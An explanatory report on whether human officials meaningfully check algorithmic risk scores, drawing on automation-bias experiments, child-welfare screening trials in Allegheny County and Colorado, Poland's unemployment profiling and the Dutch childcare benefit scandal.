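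The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, even though they could see how each characteristic, including gender, had counted for or against an applicant. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) draws on a Stanford analysis to suggest why. Explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to look closely. A caseworker can check "missed a hearing in March" by opening the file, but checking a list of forty weighted factors takes longer than deciding the case, so most people won't check the list.

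*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of making people do more work when they check an AI's output. Its participants were 2,784 online workers, not officials, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Half the workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them. Those with the extra work flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy didn't fall, and on a simple comparison it was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%.

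Only people who disagreed with the AI had to do the extra work, as with the duty to give reasons in Kentucky. An agency that wants a prompt to make staff reflect should probably also show it when they accept a recommendation, for instance by asking which document in the file supports the recommendation. This takes time on every case, including the many where the tool is right, and it achieves little if staff can paste the same sentence each time.

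*Rewards.* In the same experiment, a 75-pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. A larger bonus might have, but the workers may already have been trying as hard as they could.

Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more of the planted errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall. An agency could hardly hire people for their scepticism, but it could avoid assigning a system's keenest supporters to check it. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, training helped only with commission errors.

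People may learn more from feedback than from a course. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people who learn the right answer after each case get better at judging both their own accuracy and the AI's. Officials seldom get such feedback, and a judge never learns whether someone was jailed needlessly. A judge could learn to be cautious from such one-sided feedback without learning when the tool is wrong.

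### Planted errors as a test of vigilance

Beck and colleagues scored workers on the final seven tables, in which four figures were wrong and three were right. Someone who rejected every figure would have caught all four errors and scored 57%. The average worker scored only about 10 points higher. If an agency plants errors to test its own staff, a high catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence that they are vigilant.

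The type of error matters even more. Workers corrected 82% of figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's rules about what counts as a company's emissions. A housing office that tested its staff with misspelt names and transposed dates could record a high detection rate without learning whether they would notice a score that misrepresented an applicant's circumstances. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

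The timing of the test matters too. Spatola reports from his own research that people who got direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time than people whose AI helped them to deliberate. When the AI later made mistakes, they were less able to spot even obvious ones because of this habit. His article gives no figures to show how quickly this happens, but it implies that a test in a caseworker's first week will make oversight look better than it is a year later. Beck and colleagues found that three early errors, or three early correct answers, had no effect on how people treated the next seven. Perhaps ten tables are too few to form or break a habit of reliance.

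Such a test is practical for a large office but harder for a small one, and it can't fairly rank individual caseworkers. Suppose each caseworker handles 40 files a day and the agency plants one false file in every 50. An office of 20 caseworkers would get through 400 planted files in 25 working days. If they caught 70%, the margin of error would be about 4 or 5 points either way. A single caseworker would need more than 60 working days to reach 50 planted files, and the margin would still be about 13 points. The agency must also write believable files and make sure no planted decision reaches a real person.

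### Why the results differ, and which ones resemble a public office

Some of these results seem to conflict only because the experiments compared different things. The Dutch design tested whether people trust an algorithm more than an expert. The admissions experiment tested whether a different score changes the decision, and the Dane County trial tested whether having the advice changes it. An official could rely heavily on advice from both algorithms and experts and still show no effect in the Dutch design.

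The experiments also differ in who took part and what depended on their choices:

| Experiment | Who decided | Public officials? | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin bail trial | Court commissioners | Yes | Cash bail for real defendants |
| Dutch teacher assessments | Members of the public, later civil servants | Only in the third experiment | Nothing outside the experiment |
| Joint Research Centre | Human-resources and banking staff | No | A few euros |
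| Green and Chen | Participants in a simulation | No | Nothing outside the experiment |
| University admissions | Admissions officers | No | Real places at a university |
| Tumour-cell estimates | Pathology experts | No | No patient's treatment |
| Emissions figures | Online workers | No | A possible 75-pence bonus |

In the two experiments with real consequences, the advice had either a small effect on decisions or no measurable effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly find at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions so far. The professionals in these experiments also had a lot of other information, and nobody required them to follow the score, so the results don't show that professionals resist advice when the decision matters. The pathologists were also experts, and the AI's number changed their judgments considerably. The number was a direct answer to the question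 they faced, which is hard to judge by eye. The admissions score only predicted what the university would have done in the past, which reviewers were free to consider irrelevant.

Time pressure makes people rely more on algorithmic advice, although time limits in experiments last minutes and heavy caseloads last years. Spatola argues that where an organisation rewards speed and standard outputs, accepting the system's answer becomes reasonable for staff, and they gradually become less willing to question it. Yet in Kentucky and Virginia, scores influenced judges less as they kept using them. One possible reason is that following a score saves a judge very little work, since the judge has to hold the hearing anyway, whereas a caseworker who accepts a recommendation can close the file and move on to the next.

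These experiments reproduce the risk of blame less well than any other condition. Nobody in the simulations risked a newspaper story or a disciplinary hearing for overriding a tool that turned out to be right. If Albright is correct that judges follow a default partly to protect themselves from blame, experiments without that risk will underestimate deference. The Dane County commissioners did face public criticism if a released defendant committed a crime, but they had long experience of deciding without the tool and could modify or ignore its recommendation.

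The Wisconsin trial is therefore good evidence about courts, where lawyers on both sides can point out what a score leaves out. It is weaker evidence about a welfare office where one junior official sees the file, has a few minutes for it, and must explain to a supervisor any decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. These conditions seem to increase reliance on the algorithm, and none of the experiments combined them all.

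## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence that officials can use a score and still judge for themselves comes from child-welfare hotlines, especially the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Staff there decide which reports about children the county will investigate, and since August 2016 they have seen a risk score when deciding. Some of the scores displayed during the tool's first year and a half were wrong, and these accidental errors let researchers see whether staff noticed.

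### How the county scores a call

The most serious reports allege child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, and staff must investigate them (Allegheny County Department of Human Services [DHS], 2024). The county may dismiss other reports, which concern a risk of harm, so the score can affect decisions only about those reports.

Suppose a teacher phones about two brothers who often come to school hungry. The call worker writes down the report and can look the family up in the county's records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses those records too, including past child-welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health, for everyone connected with the call. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes how the first version turned them into a number:

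1. One model estimated the chance that each child would later live outside the home. Another estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again.
2. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, where 20 meant the riskiest twentieth of cases.
3. The worker saw one number, the highest score from either model for any child on the call.
4. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker then needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the call.

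If the younger brother scored 12 for placement and 19 for another report, the screen would show a 19 without explaining it, and the worker could dismiss the call alone. If he scored 19 for placement, the screen would add the label but still not explain the number, and the worker would have to ask before dismissing the call.

These rules date from 2016 and 2017. The county introduced a second version in December 2018 (Allegheny County DHS, 2019). *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists changes to the outcomes, the predictors and the policy. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the score as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

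### When the displayed scores were wrong

The fault was in the live database queries, which wrongly returned zero for some items, so a family with a long history could look like a family with none. The county found and disclosed the problem. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, then compared the score each worker had seen with the one the tool should have displayed, which the county could recalculate from the corrected records. Its data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, and it left out those that staff had to investigate anyway.

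Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, but the kinds of calls they investigated changed, which indicates that they were using it. Among families whose correct score would have earned the "mandatory" label, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff did not simply follow the displayed score. If they had, they would have investigated calls showing the same score at the same rate, whatever the correct score was. Among calls showing a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one shown, and about 30% of the rest. The social workers who visited these families seem to have agreed with them, since they opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and 15% in the second.

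Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the label and 57% of those given it by mistake. Below the top band of scores, they treated calls with inflated scores much like calls with correct ones. Perhaps, as with bail, they worried more about wrongly letting a case go than about intervening needlessly.

Oddly, staff investigated families who should have carried the label at about the same rate whether or not it appeared, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. So the label can't easily explain why their investigation rate rose after 2016. The tool may have made staff look more closely at family history in general, including on calls where the score was wrong.

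The study also tested staff on a fairly easy kind of error. A false zero contradicts a record that the worker can open, and most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. It is harder to notice when a correctly calculated score is misleading about a particular child, and the glitch provides little evidence of whether staff can do that. Still, people don't always use the information available to them, as Skitka's experiment showed.

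### The racial gap with and without the workers

In 2022 Cheng and colleagues published a study of whether the county's workers widened or narrowed the racial gap that the tool would have produced alone. The county then sent them better data, because the original file sometimes confused one child with another. The corrected figures are in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*:

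| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The last row is hypothetical. The researchers assumed that a tool deciding alone would send an investigator to every child it labelled high risk. That would mean investigating about 59% of these Black and white children, compared with the workers' 47%, so part of the tool's wider gap could come from a low threshold. But if only the "mandatory" label triggered an investigation, there would be far fewer investigations and the gap would still be 11.7 points, wider than the workers' gap.

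The first two rows are nearly the same, though. The final-decision mandate protected against the tool here, because the workers kept it from widening the gap. But the tool did very little to narrow the gap already in the workers' decisions, although some people had hoped it would correct the workers' own bias.

In interviews for the original study, workers said they looked at the family's situation as a whole and adjusted for the tool's limitations. They also disagreed with the tool's designers about what counted as a correct decision. For that reason, Stapleton and colleagues compare grading workers on the tool's chosen outcomes to judging a player at a game "they are not actually playing". Correcting the study's data also reversed its accuracy results. In the original data, the tool alone was right more often than the workers, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but in the corrected data the workers were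 right more often, by 50.4% to 48.4%. The researchers no longer think either result settles the question.

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, gave similar reasons when they disagreed with a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman et al., 2026) examines transcripts of their discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and noticed very high or very low ones. When their own view differed, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and on particular risk factors, and lacked context. They did not object in principle to using a score, but they seldom changed a decision to match it. Their complaints are reasonable, but someone who has already decided could make them about any score, right or wrong.

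### A randomised trial in Colorado

Neither Allegheny study can show whether children were better off because staff had a score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this with a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, which they don't name. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to go through new reports. Someone read each report aloud, and for a random half of households the team could then look up a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. Workers could ignore the score without consequences for their careers. They wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The team discussed each case until everyone agreed.

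Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which are independent of the child-protection agency's judgements. Admissions for injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. An index that combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children with the worst index values fell from 1.5% to 0.6%.

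This evidence is encouraging but limited. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them or the test on the worst cases. They found no clear change in later reports or removals, though the trial was too small to detect a moderate change in removals. The trial was also part of a research programme led by two of the people who built the Allegheny tool.

The improvement came from teams choosing differently among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or investigate high-scoring children more often than before, so an auditor who checked how closely decisions followed the scores would have concluded that the tool did nothing. When teams had the score, investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Children the teams chose not to investigate also came to less harm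 afterwards.

Changes in the teams' notes may help explain why their choices improved. With the score available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention custody or other children in the family, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history and so freed the team to think about what had changed. For example, a child with a score of 20 may not need another investigation if one took place six months ago, while a child with a score of 9 may need one because a new adult is living in the house. Counting words is a rough way to measure attention, so this explanation is less certain than the finding that the choices improved.

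To test whether children would have done better still if the score alone had decided, Grimon and Mills estimated the results of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, on assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Under realistic assumptions, the teams with the tool did slightly better, but the difference was small enough that the two may have done equally well. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children, without a matching reduction in harm. The evidence on Black children is weaker because the trial included only 170 of them. Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with it that gap almost disappeared.

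In a second trial, access to a score led officials to follow it more closely. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the ordinary case records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and barely changed for the rest. Reports of further maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that the racial gap had widened. Both offices improved their results with a score, but only Northampton's acted on high scores more often, so how closely officials follow a score is a poor guide to whether it helps them.

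### What the workers had, and what new staff may lack

These child-welfare workers knew things that the tool left out, which could help them catch its mistakes even if it predicted better than they did. Green doubts that staff can do this. The Colorado designers could not feed the new report into the model, so only the team had the most recent evidence, and Grimon and Mills think this helped workers see what they contributed. In Allegheny County, workers could also open the underlying records, which is probably how they avoided being misled by the false zeros.

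Staff had time to use this information. In Colorado, five people took part in the discussions, a quarter of which lasted 15 minutes or more. Staff were also allowed to depart from the score. Even in Allegheny County, where overriding a "mandatory" label required a supervisor's approval, they dismissed about a third of the labelled calls. Welfare offices elsewhere have seen far fewer overrides.

The Allegheny workers in the 2020 study had another advantage. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a family's records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers who started after the launch would do as well.

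There is some reason to doubt it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. Senior workers were also far more likely to investigate, even after the researchers accounted for the score and other features of the case. This doesn't prove that newcomers defer to the scores, because they may have learned in training to weigh the same factors the model uses, and the senior workers may have been too cautious. But a newcomer who has never judged a call without a score has no experience of doing so to rely on when the score is wrong. Because hotlines lose staff quickly, many workers may end up in this position.

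New staff still hear the call and can still open the records, but they are less certain to have enough time. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's page about the system, presents it as a way to analyse data that staff would need "significant time" to go through by hand. A manager could let workers spend the time saved on harder questions, as seems to have happened in Colorado, or could give them more calls. Someone in their second month may also have less authority in practice when they have to persuade a supervisor that a score of 18 is wrong.

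An agency could deal with the lack of experience by hiding the score on a random share of calls. The Colorado teams worked this way for 17 months, with no score visible for half of their households. This practice would keep everyone able to decide without the score and show managers what staff decide without it. But some families would miss whatever benefit the score brings.

### Criticisms and the county's replies

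One objection is that the tool predicts what the child-welfare system will do, not what will happen to the child. Caseworkers and judges decide which children to remove, so if they have been quicker to remove children from poor families, those families will get higher scores. The county's page now describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm", which sounds like a direct measure of danger, whereas the 2024 description referred to court-ordered removal. The Colorado trial offers a partial defence, because children with higher scores there had more of the hospital visits that researchers associate with maltreatment. A score trained on removals can therefore help predict harm, though it may still be too high for some groups.

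Another objection is that the county's data record parents who get drug treatment or counselling through a public service but may miss those who pay privately. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for one version of this problem. Among families who should have carried the "mandatory" label, they found no relation between neighbourhood poverty and the chance of an investigation. So workers weren't sparing better-off families with high scores, but this doesn't show that the right families got high scores.

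A similar criticism concerns disability. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of harms involving AI, summarises an American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found higher scores for households with disabled residents and higher rates of investigation for Black families. A human final decision is a weak protection here. The first version used behavioural-health records but displayed only a number, so a worker who saw a score of 17 couldn't tell whether a mother's treatment for depression had added one point or six, and couldn't adjust for it. The people who choose the predictors are much better placed to correct this than the worker who takes the call.

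The county's general reply is that the tool supports professional judgement and doesn't replace it, and the research on wrong scores supports this. Dalton, speaking for the county, told StateScoop that the data "of course has biases in it" but that such tools help workers make less biased decisions than "gut alone". The corrected figures support this only slightly for race, where the gap fell from 7.8 points to 7.1, and they don't cover disability. The county also cites an independent ethical review, which found the tool appropriate largely because it was more accurate than earlier methods. The tool may be more accurate, but the accuracy results in the 2022 study reversed when the researchers cleaned the data, so the review's conclusion depends on a comparison that is hard to make reliably.

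A federal inquiry into whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities has been open since 2022 and had produced no public findings by July 2026, according to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an investigation by a campaigning newsletter.

### The tool in 2026

The same newsletter describes a $6 million federal programme that offers child-welfare agencies up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 to pilot predictive analytics, including at hotlines. Applications closed on 13 July 2026.

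Allegheny County still uses its own tool. According to the county's page in late October 2026, call screeners and supervisors use the score and their experience to decide whether to open an investigation, provide services or offer less intrusive help. The page has no current threshold and no information on whether a worker still needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss a high-scoring call.

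## Welfare offices in Poland and the Netherlands

Call screeners in Allegheny County could check a score against a family's records, and they often overruled it. Welfare officials in Poland and the Netherlands also had the formal power to disagree with a computer's output, but they had far less information to judge it by. Polish clerks almost never did so. Dutch reviewers had to check benefit claims without knowing why the software had picked them.

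### How Polish job centres sorted the unemployed

Poland's job centres, in almost 350 towns and cities, can't afford to help everyone who registers. In 2014 the government introduced a scoring system to decide who could get what. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, describes most of the process:

1. When people registered, the centre recorded eight facts about them, including age, gender, disability and time out of work.
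2. A clerk then interviewed them at a computer to collect the rest of the 24 data points. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to pick each answer from a list. There were 22 permitted answers to a question about the main obstacle to finding work.
3. The software gave each item between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of country reports on digital rights.
4. The total placed the person in one of three profiles.
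5. The clerk accepted or refused the result.

The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for:

| Profile | Who was in it | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Qualified, active people likely to find work soon | 2–5% | Little attention, but possibly a business grant or training voucher |
| II | People who lacked some skills or education | About two thirds | The widest choice, and most of the money |
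| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | About 30% | Very little in practice |

A hypothetical 52-year-old woman with a bad back has been out of work for two years and wants to retrain as a bookkeeper. Her points put her in profile III. The clerk has just talked to her and thinks she would finish the course, but she can't apply unless the clerk rejects the computer's result.

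### Why clerks left the result alone

Clerks changed just under 1 in 100 of the system's results, according to early statistics that AlgorithmWatch reports. They mostly had no time to consider a profile in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the authorities had also encouraged trust in the system by promoting its numbers as objective, in contrast with the "subjective" assessments of frontline staff.

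*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, uses the Polish clerks as a warning, drawing on interviews from Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022). The clerks' fear was reasonable. Their handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer who had helped to design the tool told staff in the pilot not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Nobody had to explain accepting a profile, so agreeing was the safe choice whatever the official thought, as it was for Kentucky's bail judges.

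EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged or prohibited clerks from overriding results. Clerks also lacked training and clear guidelines on when to override, and the screen made it hard to tell whether a result suited the person in front of them.

Practice varied a lot between offices, though. In many, the computer's result was effectively the decision. In others, staff treated the result as one part of a broader assessment, and sometimes adjusted the decision to what the unemployed person wanted. A national average hides this variation. If one office in ten changed 8% of its results and the rest changed none, the national average would be 0.8%, assuming offices of equal size.

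The figure also misses any influence clerks had before the score appeared. The clerk chose the answers from the list, so a clerk who wanted to get the woman onto her course could have picked a milder obstacle and accepted the resulting profile, and the system would have recorded no override. We don't know how often this happened, but because it was possible, a low override rate doesn't prove that clerks had no effect on the profiles.

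### What a low override rate can mean

An override rate of just under 1% looks like proof that nobody was checking. But it is also what we would see if the tool was nearly always right and the clerks were alert. Here are three imaginary job centres that each profile 10,000 people:

| | Good tool, alert clerks | Poor tool, passive clerks | Poor tool, haphazard clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the tool | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
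| Wrong results that clerks put right | 80 | 82 | 18 |
| Right results that clerks made wrong | 10 | 8 | 72 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| People who end up in the wrong profile | 30 | 1,926 | 2,054 |

All three centres would report the same override rate. A higher rate wouldn't be conclusive either, because the haphazard clerks could override twice as often and do twice as much damage.

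The rate becomes much more informative once we know how often the tool is wrong, because clerks can't correct more errors than they make overrides:

share of errors caught ≤ override rate / error rate

If the tool is wrong for 5% of people, an override rate of 0.9% means clerks caught at most 0.9/5, or 18%, of the errors. They could have caught more than half only if the tool was wrong less than 1.8% of the time.

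It seems unlikely that the Polish tool was that good. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because the scoring rules treated women differently from men, and because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. However, these findings don't measure how often the tool was wrong. A job centre might dislike an accurate tool because it takes up time, and a group can be overrepresented in profile III because its members do face more obstacles. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska note in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that outsiders often can't even find out whether the underlying statistics were sound, because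 their access to such algorithms is restricted.

Checking who later found a job wouldn't show how often the tool was wrong. People in profile III got very little help, so many would probably have stayed unemployed even if the tool had misjudged them. Their unemployment would then seem to confirm the tool's judgment.

The best evidence that Polish clerks were passive is what they and their managers said about the work. The override rate fits that account but couldn't establish it alone. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, a court might not need to know why clerks followed the result, but an agency does, because passive clerks need time and protection, while alert clerks with a good tool need neither.

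To tell the two apart, an agency has to count overrides separately for results known to be wrong and results known to be right. Allegheny County could do this because a fault had produced wrong scores. A job centre could plant some wrong profiles, or ask experienced advisers to interview a random sample of people without seeing the software's results. Suppose these advisers agree that 60 of 500 people are in the wrong profile. If the ordinary clerks had changed 50 of those 60 and only 5 of the other 440, they were exercising judgement. Changing only 3 of the 60 would show that they weren't, even if they said they had looked carefully. Advisers won't always agree on the right profile, and where they don't, it is hard to call either the tool or the clerk mistaken. It would still be useful to count these cases, because they are the ones where the final decision depends most on who makes it.

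### A ruling about data, and the end of profiling

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in the country's constitutional court. Five judges unanimously struck down the provision that let the government decide by regulation which data the tool would use (Constitutional Tribunal, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, 2018). The Polish constitution requires an act of parliament to set the rules for collecting personal information. The judges gave the government 12 months before the provision lapsed.

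The Constitutional Tribunal also rejected the Commissioner's argument about appeals, holding that it was constitutional for the law to give people no separate appeal against their profile. A person in profile III who thought the result was wrong therefore depended heavily on the clerk, and clerks almost never changed a profile.

The judges did not rule on whether clerks really made the decisions. The government could have complied with the ruling by writing the 24 data points into an act of parliament and keeping the scheme. Instead, after years of criticism, it abolished the scheme, which ended in 2019. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, had used freedom-of-information law to get the interview questions and scoring rules, and had gone to court in one dispute. Once it published them, unemployed people could understand their profiles better, and some learned which answers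 to give. The clerks saw every individual result but were in no position to stop profiling, which ended under pressure from campaigners, auditors, the Commissioner and judges, who all looked at the system as a whole.

### The Dutch model that chose which parents to check

In the Netherlands, the tax authority also pays childcare benefit. It pays parents in advance and can reclaim the money later if the claim is wrong. Its staff could not check every claim by hand, so it used a risk classification model to choose which ones to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning system that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Those with the highest scores went to an official for manual review.

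One factor in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that this gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Amnesty regards this as racial profiling and thinks it shows that the people who designed or used the system assumed some nationalities were more prone to fraud.

The official who reviewed a high-scoring claim was not told why the score was high. For example, she might have been reviewing a claim for three days of childcare a week from a low-income mother who wasn't a Dutch citizen. The model could have picked it because of the hours, the income, the citizenship or some combination. If the official had known that the hours raised the score, she could have asked the childcare centre to confirm them and closed the file; if it was citizenship, she could have discounted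 the score or complained. Without a reason, she could only treat the whole claim as suspect and look for something wrong.

She would also have little chance of noticing the discrimination. Each file she received would contain something worth checking, and she wouldn't see the similar claims by Dutch citizens that the model had not flagged. The people who built the model, or an auditor with access to all the scores, could have found the pattern by comparing the two groups.

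### Separating the model from the law and the managers

According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families and a disproportionate number from ethnic minorities. Many had to repay sums they could not afford. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

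The model can't have ruined families on its own, although people often tell the story that way. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of questions and answers about its report, calls the model a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), published in December 2020, focused mainly on the law and the people who applied it.

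Dutch parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. Under the tax authority's reading of the law, parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share lost the entire benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000. The benefit covers €9,000, and the parents owe the remaining €1,000 but have receipts for only €800. If the benefit were 90% of the €9,800 in costs they can prove, they would be entitled to €8,820 and would repay €180. Under the tax authority's reading, they would have to repay the full €9,000. The law had no general hardship clause that would have let an official reduce this amount.

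Officials hunting for organised fraud investigated childminding agencies and treated all the parents who used a suspect agency as a group. They stopped payments to hundreds of families without first examining each case. The inquiry also heard that a lawyer inside the tax authority had advised in 2017 that it had acted wrongly in one such investigation and should compensate the parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice. Ministers made matters worse by pressing for the campaign against fraud to fund itself from the money it recovered.

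The model helped decide who faced this treatment. The group investigations and the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families without it. If the rule had been proportionate, the family in the example would have received a tiresome letter and lost €180, whether or not a model had picked them. But the model made non-citizens more likely to face a rule that punished small mistakes severely, which was a separate wrong and would have been one even if the sums had been small.

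The Dutch data-protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. It kept records of Dutch people's second nationalities long after it needed them, and in May 2018 still held them for 1.4 million people. It also used nationality in the risk model, and its staff used nationality when they looked for organised fraud. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. In the third use, humans were choosing whom to suspect, so putting humans in charge of selection wouldn't have prevented discrimination.

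The strict law also made the manual review a very weak check on the model. The model estimated the chance that a claim was inaccurate, not the chance that it was fraudulent, and many honest claims contain a mistake or lack a receipt. A reviewer who examined a flagged claim closely would often find such a problem. She could then report that the model had been right, even if the same scrutiny of low-scoring claims would have found just as many problems. Because the rule fixed the consequence of a missing receipt, she had little freedom to decide that it didn't matter, so a more attentive reviewer might have found more missing receipts and done more harm.

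### Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention

The Dutch data-protection authority has since published guidance on what a reviewer needs, first as a draft for consultation in March 2025 and then in final form that July. The reviewer's intervention should serve a practical purpose and "not merely be symbolic", according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice about the guidance.

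The draft's requirements resemble what the Polish and Dutch officials lacked. Reviewers should be able to use information that the algorithm doesn't have, and to contact the person if something looks odd. They should understand roughly how the algorithm reaches its results and which factors it uses. They need enough time, though the draft sets no minimum because the right amount depends on the decision. They must be able to overrule the algorithm without being punished for an honest mistake.

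The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also considers how results appear on the reviewer's screen. A fraud score shown in red can give the impression that somebody has already committed fraud, and the label "potential fraudster" can influence how the reviewer interprets everything they read next. In its draft, the authority suggests replacing the single general score with a description of the particular risk, so that the reviewer has something to check. Such a description would have helped the Dutch official with the childcare claim more than training about bias.

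The draft sensibly recommends counting how often reviewers override the algorithm's result, but only as a starting point for further investigation. It also proposes testing reviewers with planted errors, which it calls mystery shopping. It warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to challenge the algorithm, as happened in Poland when clerks learned that the system recorded their changes. An organisation that counts overrides would therefore have to convince its staff that it doesn't consider them offences. The final guidance keeps override rates among the things to monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

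Another of its proposals addresses the weakness of the childcare reviews. The organisation can mix some randomly chosen cases in with those the algorithm selected, so that reviewers can't assume every file is suspicious. This also tests the algorithm, but only if reviewers can't tell which files are which. If they find mistakes in 60% of the selected claims and 55% of the random ones, the algorithm is adding very little, and reviewers are mostly finding mistakes that are common in all claims.

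The guidance isn't meant as a checklist, and it leaves organisations to judge how much time or understanding is enough. It also doesn't cover whether an organisation should use an algorithm for the decision at all, although it warns readers not to let questions about the reviewer distract them from a decision that is itself unethical. A childcare reviewer with plenty of time, a clear screen and a full explanation of the score would still have had to apply the all-or-nothing rule.

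### More than a hundred selection tools

The tax authority still uses computers to select people for checks. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised in October that it may do so without a special law if it meets certain conditions. The tax authority must investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and re-examine it periodically. Selection must have no significant consequences for a person until a human has meaningfully reviewed the case, and people must be able to find out that the selection takes place. The condition about consequences matters most because, in the scandal, families lost their payments before anyone had looked properly at their claims.

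The regulator then asked the tax authority which selection tools it was using. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) reports more than 100, the oldest from the mid-1990s. Most are sets of rules, and only a few involve machine learning. For 40% of the tools, staff had chosen the selection criteria from general experience, and for almost 15% nobody had recorded where the criteria came from. The tax authority had assessed the privacy risks of fewer than 10% of the tools and had tested very few for bias.

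It reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%. The first figure did not reassure the regulator, which told the tax authority to find out whether the intervention was meaningful. The regulator said time pressure or an unclear system could mean that a decision still counted as solely automated.

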